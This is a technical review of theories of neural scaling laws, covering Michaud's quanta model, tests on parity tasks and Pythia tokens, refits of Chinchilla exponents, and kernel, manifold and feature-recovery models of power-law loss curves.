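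Pass@k can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may reach the right answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. If a guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, 256 attempts will include a correct guess 23% of the time. Conversely, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The test is meaningful only with a stated number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability and would therefore appear to have every ability already if given unlimited attempts. Pass@k also measures only answers, so it can't establish whether training formed a new mechanism or strengthened an old one.

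The experiments suggest that a short run of reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Results from longer runs and invented tasks are hard to explain unless reinforcement learning can also teach new combinations of abilities. It is less clear how far this extends at the leading laboratories, because these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that computation for reinforcement learning has grown much faster than computation for pretraining.

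### Changes in representation

Li and colleagues looked inside models at each stage. They passed 15,000 text sequences through a model, recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, and calculated how evenly the activations vary across different directions:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If four directions have 25% each, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

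In the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the effective rank changed direction twice while the loss fell steadily. It collapsed during the first steps, as the learning rate rose. It then grew by a factor of two to three, while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences. Later it shrank, and most of the gain in accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this period. Accuracy on SciQ, a test of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the growth and the later shrinkage. Li and colleagues reproduced the whole sequence in a small linear model when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens.

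The later stages of training moved the effective rank in different directions. The researchers followed Tülu 3.1, an open model of eight billion parameters, through three of them:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | Rises |
| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts, scored by a program | Falls |

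The fall is consistent with the narrowing in pass@256, since a model that relies on fewer approaches might use fewer directions. But Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and reinforcement learning always came last in this recipe, so its place in the training order could have contributed to the fall.

Effective rank also doesn't count features or measure their importance. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ dropped from 84% to 23%, while removing the top directions had little effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on directions with little variance. With superposition, a layer can gain features while its variance becomes more concentrated, so a falling rank is compatible with either side of the dispute.

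### Michaud's conjecture

Eric Michaud helped develop the theory that networks learn many separate skills, called quanta. In January 2026, he conjectured that pretraining now mostly adds mechanisms that a model rarely uses, while reinforcement learning adds widely used ones that are hard to learn.

The rule that learning time grows with difficulty and shrinks with frequency makes this plausible. A large model soon learns whatever is both common and easy, which leaves mechanisms that are rare or difficult. Pretraining can keep teaching the rare ones because every token provides a signal, including the tokens of an obscure fact. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. That makes it a poor way to teach thousands of facts, but it could strengthen a habit that helps with many problems, such as checking a calculation or abandoning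 an approach that isn't working.

None of the experiments above tests the conjecture. Researchers could test it by training a crosscoder on a model before and after reinforcement learning, finding the features that changed most, and removing them one at a time. If Michaud is right, removing one should hurt performance on many unrelated kinds of problem. If each removal affects only one narrow kind of problem, or if the features were already strong before reinforcement learning and only their connection to the output changed, the conjecture would be wrong about what reinforcement learning adds.

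## Scaling laws as the sum of many learned skills

Michaud's conjecture about reinforcement learning grew out of a theory of scaling laws that he and his colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They suggest that a network's average loss falls smoothly because the decline is the sum of a very large number of small, abrupt improvements. Each improvement comes from learning one skill or piece of knowledge, which they call a quantum. If they are right, the exponent in a scaling law depends on how often each skill is needed to predict the training text.

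### Premises and derivation

The theory has three premises:

1. Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts. A network has either learned each one or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network, or one with more training, gets further down the same list.
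3. The use frequencies of the skills follow a power law.

Under the third premise, the k-th skill on the list helps on a share of the training examples equal to

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. The number ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. Frequencies of this kind are called Zipfian, and the frequencies of words in ordinary text roughly follow the same pattern.

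Suppose that each example depends on only one skill and that learning any skill lowers the loss on its examples by the same amount d. A network that has learned the first n skills still loses d on every example that needs a later one. Its excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss, is therefore

excess = d × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ d × n^−a / (a ζ(a+1))

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve k^−(a+1) to the right of n, which is n^−a / a. The argument does not require equal gains. If rare skills bring larger gains, because the network's predictions were worse without them, the result can be a power law with a slowly changing logarithmic correction.

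The number of skills learned depends on the resource that limits it:

- If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills. Its excess loss is proportional to N^−a.
- If the network makes many passes through a fixed set of D examples and needs to see τ different examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill it learns is the one with D × p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss to D^−a/(a+1).
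- If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, the same calculation gives an exponent of a/(a+1) for the number of steps.

With a = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters and 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, for data and steps. The 100th skill takes 100^1.4, or about 630, times as long to learn as the first:

| Skill | Share of examples that need it | Time to learn (first skill = 1) | Excess loss left once the network has learned this skill and all earlier ones |
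|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 32% | 1 | 68% |
| 10th | 1.3% | 25 | 31% |
| 100th | 0.051% | 630 | 13% |
| 1,000th | 0.0020% | 16,000 | 5% |

Going from ten skills to 100 takes 25 times as much training and removes about 60% of the remaining excess loss, and so does going from 100 to 1,000.

The theory's second premise assumes that the skills that matter most for average loss are learned first, so the theory isn't evidence that important features are learned early.

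*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a language model that can in principle carry out some computations that an ordinary transformer can't. To explain why this might also make pretraining more efficient, it adapts the quanta theory to architectures of different expressive power. Under the theory's basic formula, for example, an architecture that halved the number of parameters each skill takes up would lower the loss as much as doubling the network's parameters, and the exponent would stay the same.

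### Earlier versions of the idea

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the data exponent for a simpler learner, a lookup table. The table stores every item it has seen with its correct label, and it makes a mistake only when an item is new. If item i has frequency p_i, the expected error after D examples is

error = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^D

because (1 − p_i)^D is the probability that item i has not yet come up. With Zipfian frequencies the error falls as D^−a/(a+1), the same power as in the quanta theory.

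Hutter also found that the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m), if m items are equally common, and roughly as 1/D if the frequencies fall exponentially down the list. Scaling laws for language models have much smaller exponents than 1, which in this model suggests a long list of items whose frequencies fall off slowly.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work found the same formula, independently of the work on neural networks. Any learner that masters each item after a fixed number of encounters will have this learning curve if the items' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the curve is little evidence of how the learner works.

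Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's model arguably the closest to their own. They extended the idea to model size and tested it on real networks. They also required more than one example per skill, which makes the curve less erratic.

The other part of their theory, that learning is abrupt, came from interpretability research. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) suggested that a smooth loss curve might be made up of many small transitions like the one they had studied in modular addition. Adding how often each skill is used turned this suggestion into a theory that predicts scaling exponents.

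### A test with 500 known skills

To test whether the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a data set that satisfies the premises. Each input had 100 random bits and 500 control bits, with only one control bit on. That bit indicated which of 500 tasks to solve, and each task was to compute the parity of its own set of three random bits. The task frequencies were Zipfian with a = 0.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 fresh examples. In separate runs, they trained a network repeatedly on a fixed set of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

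On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped quickly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and training steps. Each task also had a rough minimum model size and a minimum amount of data, below which the networks did not learn it.

The exponents agreed less well with the theory. For the number of steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues explain this by the learning times, which were proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1. A task ten times as rare therefore took about 6.5 times as long. More generally, if learning time is proportional to p^−c, the step exponent becomes

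a / (c(a+1))

With c = 0.81 this is 0.35, so the learning times account for less than half of the gap. Another likely cause is that the list of tasks ends at 500. On an infinite list, going from ten learned tasks to 100 removes 60% of the excess loss. On a list of 500 it removes 76%, because fewer unlearned tasks remain, and this makes the curve steeper than the formula predicts.

The other two exponents also differed somewhat from the predictions. When the researchers varied a, the exponent for model size was below the prediction for small a and above it for large a. The exponent for data was well above the prediction for small a. They stopped each of these runs when its loss on unseen examples was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rarer tasks. When they counted the tasks the networks learned later, the total grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted.

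The experiment shows that many abrupt improvements can add up to a power law. But the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data, so the experiment can't show that language has the same structure.

### Gradual and abrupt improvement on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for abrupt improvements in the Pythia models by recording the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. Average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models. The largest model did not fit the trend, and the researchers left it out.

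In the parity experiment, a network had either solved a task or not, so the loss on each example was either high or near zero. The losses on real tokens did not fall into two such groups. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

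The loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain the repeated improvements if several skills help predict the same token, just as many genes affect a person's height. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic, and tokens that depend on a single skill monogenic.

Suppose the text is "She flew to the capital of Peru," and the next token is "Lima". A model that learns to expect the name of a city might raise the probability of "Lima" from 0.0001 to 0.01. Learning to expect a South American city might raise it to 0.1, and learning that Lima is the capital of Peru might raise it to 0.9. The loss would fall from 9.2 to 4.6, then to 2.3 and then to 0.1. If models of different sizes learned different numbers of these skills, the improvement with size would look fairly gradual.

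This explanation is plausible, but it makes the first premise very hard to test, because enough small skills can reproduce any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything networks learn is discrete, and acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

The sharp drops are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had only one run at each size and a drop between two sizes could be due to chance. They note that several runs with different seeds would help show whether the average loss on such a token jumps or falls smoothly.

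Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-curve to the loss on each token:

loss(t) = final loss + drop × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

τ is the learning time, the value of t at which half of the drop has happened, and λ is the sharpness of the drop. The middle 80% of the drop spans about 4.4/λ. In the main run, which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, t was the training step. In two other sets of runs, t was the amount of training data or the size of the model.

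The researchers used these fits to work out what gives the average loss its shape:

1. They shifted all the tokens' curves so that the learning times coincided, and averaged them to get one typical drop. The drops had much the same shape whether they came early or late.
2. They counted how many tokens had each learning time. Many tokens came early and progressively fewer came later, approximately as a power law.
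3. They gave every token the same typical drop, placed it at that token's own learning time, and added up the results.

The total closely matched the measured speed at which the average loss fell with steps, data and model size. In much smaller models with different training text and tokenizers, the same reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation in that speed. Models learned common tokens before rare ones, as the quanta theory would suggest. They also learned tokens that depend on a few earlier words before those that depend on a long stretch of text, and tokens in books or general web pages before those in code.

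This is good evidence that differences in learning time shape the loss curve, but weaker evidence for discrete skills. The procedure gives every token one learning time, even if the token improves in several stages, and an S-curve can be gradual as well as sharp. The fitted curves also already add up to the observed loss, so the only test is whether replacing them all with one typical drop changes the total. If most drops are short compared with the whole run, the total won't change much, whatever their exact shape.

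Predicting one token can require several skills, each of which can also help with millions of other tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy to predict when the model learns the last pattern required for it. In the polygenic account, each skill lowers the token's loss a little. These two possibilities give different loss curves for a token such as "Lima", but fitting a curve with a single drop can't distinguish them.

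In the same study, the loss on each example token dropped at a similar time and in a similar way across three runs with different seeds. However, Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia runs of the same size learned elementary tasks at widely different steps. The two results may be compatible, since timing could be stable for many tokens but vary for those that need a particular attention pattern, though neither study tested this.

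Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, which let them control the difficulty of the data. When all ten lengths were equally common, the model learned the short expressions first, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of as a power law. This supports the idea that a power law depends on the mixture of things to be learned and doesn't simply come from gradient descent.

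In another experiment, researchers increased the share of passages whose tokens a model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on unseen text then fell 11% faster. Learning times are therefore useful for choosing data, but choosing passages this way could help just as much if the model improved on them gradually.

### Clustering gradients to find skills

To test the third premise, researchers need to identify the skills in a language model and count how often it uses each one. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. For each token, they calculated how the loss on that token would change with every weight in the model's attention and feed-forward layers. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same weights should matter for both, and the two lists of slopes should point in similar directions. They measured this with

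similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

where g₁ and g₂ are the lists of slopes for the two tokens. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 and sorted them into clusters by similarity. One cluster contained many different numbers from unrelated texts, each continuing a numbered list. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, which the model usually predicted for the same reason each time. In a small model trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". Many, but not all, of the clusters looked like coherent skills.

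If the theory is correct, cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the use frequencies. The exponent of 0.083 for model size implies that cluster size should be proportional to rank^−1.08, so the 1,000th cluster should be about a twelfth of the size of the 100th. The measured exponent was −1.24, which corresponds to a ratio of about a seventeenth.

Michaud and colleagues estimate that their method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this is rough agreement. In a check on the 500 parity tasks, the clusters gave an exponent of about −1.1 when the true one was −1.4, which suggests that the method can be off by more than 0.2.

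The prediction is uncertain too. The theory describes only the loss above the irreducible loss, but both 0.083 and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 describe the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula that includes an irreducible loss and obtained an exponent of 0.34, which would imply that cluster sizes fall as rank^−1.34. The measured value of −1.24 lies between the two predictions, and the method isn't precise enough to distinguish between them.

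The sample also leaves out much of what a language model does. It includes only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and it omits most tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, because these were hard to group in early experiments. The clusters therefore largely exclude induction, the clearest known example of a skill that language models acquire abruptly.

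### Skills learned out of order

The second premise is false if it means that networks always learn skills in order of frequency. The order also depends on how difficult each skill is and which other skills it requires, as the formula κ/p in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* allows. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues object that the quanta theory usually treats skills as independent, although many build on one another. They add that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that a network of dependencies might be more realistic than a list.

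But a power law does not require skills to be learned strictly in order of frequency. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the skills take ten times as long to learn as their frequency alone would suggest. Each half gives a power law in training time with exponent a/(a+1). The slower half's curve is delayed by a factor of ten, but the sum of the two is still a power law with the same exponent.

In a January 2026 essay, Michaud points out that a network can also miss every M-th skill without changing the exponent. For example, a network with a = 0.4 that never learns the 10th, 20th, 30th and so on misses a tenth of all skills, though these account for only 10^−1.4, or 4%, of use. Their contribution to the loss never goes away, so it raises the floor, but the loss above the new floor falls with the same exponent as before.

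The exponent does change if difficulty is related to frequency. If rarer skills are also harder, so that learning time is proportional to p^−1.5, then with a = 0.4 the exponent for steps falls from 0.29 to 0.19. The exponent therefore depends on how learning time varies with frequency across all the skills, and we can infer very little from it about when a network learned a particular skill.

### Predicted and measured exponents

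The theory predicts a relationship between two exponents that can be measured separately. If the excess loss falls as N^(−a) with model size N, it should fall as D^(−a/(a+1)) with the amount of data D. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Given the size exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, which is fairly close to the reported value.

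These figures turned out to be inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and refitted the same formula. It obtained exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The original paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.28, which noticeably worsens the predictions.

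For a size exponent of 0.35, the quanta theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26. The refitted data exponent is more than four standard errors higher.

The result also depends on the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared the Chinchilla formula with one that has an additional exponent k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With unlimited data, the second term in the brackets disappears, and the excess loss falls as N^−αk. The exponents to compare with the theory are therefore αk for size and βk for data. The table gives them for two large sets of training runs, called Farseer and SK-Grid:

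| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer, new formula | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
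| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, new formula | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In all six fits, the loss falls faster with data than the theory predicts. The gap varies a lot, and changing only the formula moves the Farseer size exponent from 0.27 to 0.13. Michaud and colleagues had already compared the exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

The Pythia training curves differ from the prediction in the opposite direction. For a size exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts a step exponent of 0.077, but the measured step exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06. All of these exponents describe the whole loss, so the comparison is rough.

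The data exponent may be high because rare skills take less time to learn than the theory assumes. Language models usually see most of their text only once, so more data also means more training steps, and the exponent depends on how fast the optimiser learns rare skills. In Liu and colleagues' Domino model, from *Physics of Skill Learning*, every skill takes the same time to learn once the previous one is finished. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps is a, the same as for model size. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are equal to within their errors, as this model predicts.

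The Domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, which is untrue of a Zipfian list. With a = 0.4, the 100th skill is only 1.4% more common than the 101st. But the more detailed equations behind the model, in which skills compete for a share of every update, lead to a similar result. For an infinite list with a = 0.4, they imply that the time needed to learn most of skill i is approximately proportional to

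3.1 × i + N₀ / p_i

The first term comes from competition between skills, and N₀ again stands for effort lost to noise. While the first term is larger, the network learns skills at a steady rate and the exponent is a. The second term grows as i^1.4, so it eventually overtakes the first, and the exponent then falls to a/(a+1). With N₀ = 0.1, that happens after about 300 skills. The exponent for steps could therefore lie anywhere between these two values, depending on the noise and how long training has run. Four of the six fits in the table fall in this range. The Chinchilla refit is slightly above it, but by less than the refit's margin of error, and the Farseer fit with the new formula is clearly above it.

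This makes the theory more realistic and its prediction less precise. Training repeatedly on a fixed set of text would be a stricter test, because the number of different examples of each skill then limits learning, and no optimiser can increase that number. In that case, the theory predicts an exponent of a/(a+1) even if the Domino model is correct.

### Model size and data together

In this theory, model size and data each limit how many skills a network can learn, and the tighter limit determines how many it does learn. Its excess loss should then equal the larger of two penalties, one for limited size and one for limited data, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them.

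The formula of Videau and colleagues covers both cases. If u is the penalty for size alone and v the penalty for data alone, the excess loss is

(u^(1/k) + v^(1/k))^k

When k = 1, the excess loss is the sum of the two penalties, u + v, as in the Chinchilla formula. As k approaches zero, the excess loss approaches the larger penalty, as in the simplest version of the quanta theory. If both penalties are 0.2, the excess loss is 0.4 when k = 1 and close to 0.2 when k is very small.

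For Farseer and SK-Grid, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45, which would give an excess loss of about 0.25 to 0.27 in this example. The new formula predicted runs outside the fitted range better than the Chinchilla formula did. On Farseer, its average error for runs with more data was 0.9%, compared with 2.0% for the Chinchilla formula. But for the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of runs on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, which is much closer to simple addition.

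When k is below 1, a larger model benefits more from additional data, and the quanta theory gives a reason for this. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that model size and data both limit the number of skills learned, so the benefit of increasing one depends on how much there is of the other. It adds that the theory doesn't determine exactly how the two limits combine. If skills differ in how many parameters they need, for instance, the limit could be soft, which could produce a value of k between the extremes.

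The theory explains the speed of learning less well. It assumes that extra parameters only add capacity, so two networks with capacity to spare should learn equally fast. In practice, larger models reach the same loss after fewer steps and less data. Michaud and colleagues list this mismatch among their theory's limitations. In the parity experiment, they suspected that a network's size affected both how many tasks it could fit and how well it trained.

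### Michaud's reassessment

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud proposes a weaker version of the theory, in which only some of what a network learns is discrete and the rest may improve gradually. This version fits the evidence from single tokens better than the original does. For example, induction heads and the circuits for modular addition could be discrete skills, while a model's ability to choose words that suit a formal letter could improve gradually. The exponents can still be derived if the gradual part also depends on patterns with Zipfian frequencies, because the derivation uses only the total loss that remains on patterns the network hasn't learned.

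Michaud also concedes that no clean test could yet refute the theory. Each failed prediction has a possible explanation. Several skills may act on one token, a different order of learning may leave the exponent unchanged, and the optimiser may speed up the learning of rare skills. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they let the theory fit almost any loss curve.

Forecasting a specific skill would be a stricter test. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers could predict when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help on the training text. Suppose a = 0.34 and two skills are equally difficult, but one is ten times as rare. Under the original theory, the rarer skill should first appear in models about 5.6 times as large and take ten times as many steps to learn. To test this, researchers could add two invented skills to ordinary training text at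 chosen frequencies, as they already do with parity tasks, and record the predicted model sizes and steps before training begins.

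## Mathematical models of scaling, with and without discrete skills

The quanta theory assumes that a network learns its skills one at a time. Researchers have since derived this behaviour from the mathematics of training, for networks and data simple enough to analyse. Others have derived similar power laws from models that contain no separate skills.

### Skills that appear one at a time

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* uses the same kind of data as the experiment with 500 parity tasks that tested the quanta theory. Its model contains a correct solution to every task from the start, and training only sets how strongly each solution counts. That strength is a product of two weights, so it grows along an S-curve, as in a two-layer linear network, at a rate proportional to the task's frequency. No two tasks apply to the same input, so the total loss is the sum of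 the losses on each task.

When the k-th task has a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)), this sum gives the exponents of the quanta theory, which are a for model size and a/(a+1) for data and training time. It also gives an exponent for computation, C, counted as parameters times steps. For a given C, the best model size is the one at which training ends just as the network learns the last skill it has room for, because a smaller network would stop improving too soon and a larger one would have unused room. The excess loss then falls as C^(−a/(a+2)). With a = 0.4 the exponent is 1/6, so ten times the computation removes 32% of the excess loss.

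Real networks don't start with the solutions and need extra time to find them. To estimate this delay, the researchers trained a two-layer network on one task and fitted a correction that made the mathematical model learn 22 times more slowly. The corrected model predicted when the network would learn each task in a mixture of five. With other corrections, also fitted to one task, the model predicted how many examples and hidden units each task would need. All five tasks were equally difficult, which is probably why one correction worked for all of them.

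*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that has no built-in solutions. The correct output is a weighted sum of many functions, each depending on the input only through one hidden direction. The functions are shaped so that simple correlations don't reveal these directions, so the slopes are very weak at the start, as in sparse parity. In the analysis, the network learns each direction in a sharp transition at its own time. If the weights in the sum follow a power law, these transitions add up to a loss that falls as a smooth power law in the number of steps, examples and hidden units.

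Ren and colleagues' network is trained on fresh examples at every step. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, instead asked how much anyone could learn from a fixed number of examples. Suppose the i-th direction has a strength proportional to i^−γ and the input is a list of d random numbers. Their method starts to detect that direction when the number of examples reaches roughly d × i^(2γ). No method's error can fall faster, so the delays come from the noise in a finite sample and not from a poor choice of training method. The method corresponds to gradient descent on the network's first layer with a very small learning rate.

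### From thresholds to a power law

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to features built out of simpler ones. Each hidden feature is a weighted sum of products of q input numbers, and the output combines the squares of these features. If there are d inputs, a learner that finds the features first and then combines them needs on the order of d^q examples. A standard kernel method, which treats the output as one complicated function, needs more than d^(2q). With d = 400 and q = 2, d^q is 160,000 and d^(2q) is about 26 billion.

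The power law follows in five steps:

1. The i-th feature produces a signal with strength s_i, proportional to i^−γ. The noise in an estimate from n examples is proportional to 1/√n.
2. The learner can detect the feature once the signal exceeds the noise, which happens at n_i = n_1 × i^(2γ), where n_1 is the number of examples that the strongest feature needs.
3. With n examples, the learner has therefore found the first m features, where m = (n/n_1)^(1/(2γ)).
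4. Every missing feature adds s_i² to the squared error. The remaining error is the sum of i^(−2γ) over all i greater than m, which is approximately m^(1−2γ) / (2γ − 1).
5. Putting the formula for m into this result gives an error proportional to (n/n_1)^−(1 − 1/(2γ)).

With γ = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The sum gives these values:

| Examples (strongest feature needs 1) | Features found | Error left, exact sum | Error left, power law |
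|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 24.0% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 5 | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.60% | 0.61% |

The exact curve falls in steps. Nothing improves between 100 and 121 units of data, and then the eleventh feature lowers the remaining error from 5.8% to 5.3%. The second feature removes 39% of the error that remains before it is learned, the eleventh 9%, and the 101st only 1%. Single transitions should therefore be easiest to see early in the curve, while later ones are too small to distinguish from the average, even if they are just as sharp.

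This exponent equals the quanta theory's exponent for data if 2γ = a + 1, although features here differ in strength and quanta differ in frequency. Both theories treat all features as equally hard to find, so the data a feature requires is inversely proportional to the loss it removes.

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues had to prove that the learner finds each feature at its threshold and that it can't find the feature much earlier. The second proof rules out weak features appearing well before their thresholds, which would make the sum too large. They proved the power law for γ above 1/2 when the output is a plain sum, and conjectured that it holds for more complicated outputs. When γ is below 1/2, the weak features together account for so much of the error that the curve has a different shape.

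In Wortsman Zurich and colleagues' simulations, features became detectable in the predicted order, though more gradually than in the theory. The tests of single features used γ = 0.4, so they are more direct evidence for the thresholds than for the power law. The result may not apply to language models, because the inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve and the learner was a layer-by-layer procedure that was given the number of layers of structure to look for.

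### Approximation on a data manifold

Photographs of a vase on a turntable each have millions of pixels, but if only the vase's angle differs between them, they lie along a one-dimensional curve in the space of all possible images. If the camera's height varies too, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. Mathematicians call such curves and surfaces, and their higher-dimensional equivalents, manifolds.

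In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a network divides the data manifold into small regions and fits a simple function in each. More parameters allow smaller regions. On a manifold of dimension d, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions. Within a region of width w, a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve has an error of about w², so its squared error is about w⁴. With N regions, w is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

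Under this theory, an exponent of 0.1 would mean a 40-dimensional manifold. The size exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted would give text a dimension of about 12, and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 would give about 53. The implied dimension therefore depends heavily on whether the fitted formula includes an irreducible loss.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to data. With a larger training set, the nearest training example to a new input is closer, so the loss falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent also proportional to 1/d. Each new example slightly improves predictions for nearby inputs, and no skill has to appear at any particular moment.

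To test the theory, both groups trained networks to imitate other networks with random weights, which let them choose the dimension of the data. The measured exponents matched the prediction. Bahri and colleagues found the relationship less clear for image classifiers trained on standard collections of photographs. Merging the classes into broader ones did not change the exponent, but using different images or adding noise to them changed it strongly. These results are consistent with the exponent depending on the geometry of the inputs, though a long list of skills could also produce the same exponent after the classes are merged.

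### Fixed features and their spectrum

A second explanation that does not assume discrete skills applies to networks whose features stay fixed while training adjusts only how they are combined. Extremely wide networks behave this way under some training settings. The fixed features define a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel splits into independent patterns called eigenmodes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the data vary along it. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

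If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^−(1+κ), a model with room for only P features can capture at best the P strongest modes. The remaining error is the sum of the later eigenvalues, which is proportional to P^−κ. Bahri and colleagues find that error scales with the number of training examples with the same exponent κ. They also connect the two explanations through the spectrum of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional manifold, for which κ is proportional to 1/d.

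Michaud and colleagues compare their theory, which writes the error as a sum over quanta, with an earlier kernel theory that writes it as a sum over eigenmodes. The two sums look alike, but a network with fixed features learns its modes gradually. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) worked out this process for a power-law spectrum and random training noise in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*. Modes with large eigenvalues approached their final values sooner, and more data sped up all of them. The test error reached a minimum and then rose as the effects of noise built up, so stopping early gave the best predictions.

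Gradual learning doesn't have to change the scaling exponent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, analyse a one-layer model in which the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to i^−f. The unlearned part of each feature shrinks exponentially from the first step, without a plateau. If all features count equally in the output, the loss falls with training time t as

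t^−(f − 1)/f

With f = a + 1, the exponent is a/(a+1), the same as in the quanta theory. This exponent depends on how learning times are spread across features and not on whether each feature is learned abruptly or gradually, so a smooth power law is not evidence of sudden transitions.

### Features that change during training

Models with fixed features describe language models poorly, because a language model's features form, drift and replace one another. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies what happens to the scaling exponents when features can change. It describes a task by two numbers, α and β. The k-th eigenvalue of the untrained network's kernel is proportional to k^(−α), and the error left after learning the first k modes is proportional to k^(−αβ). A small β means the untrained network's features suit the task badly.

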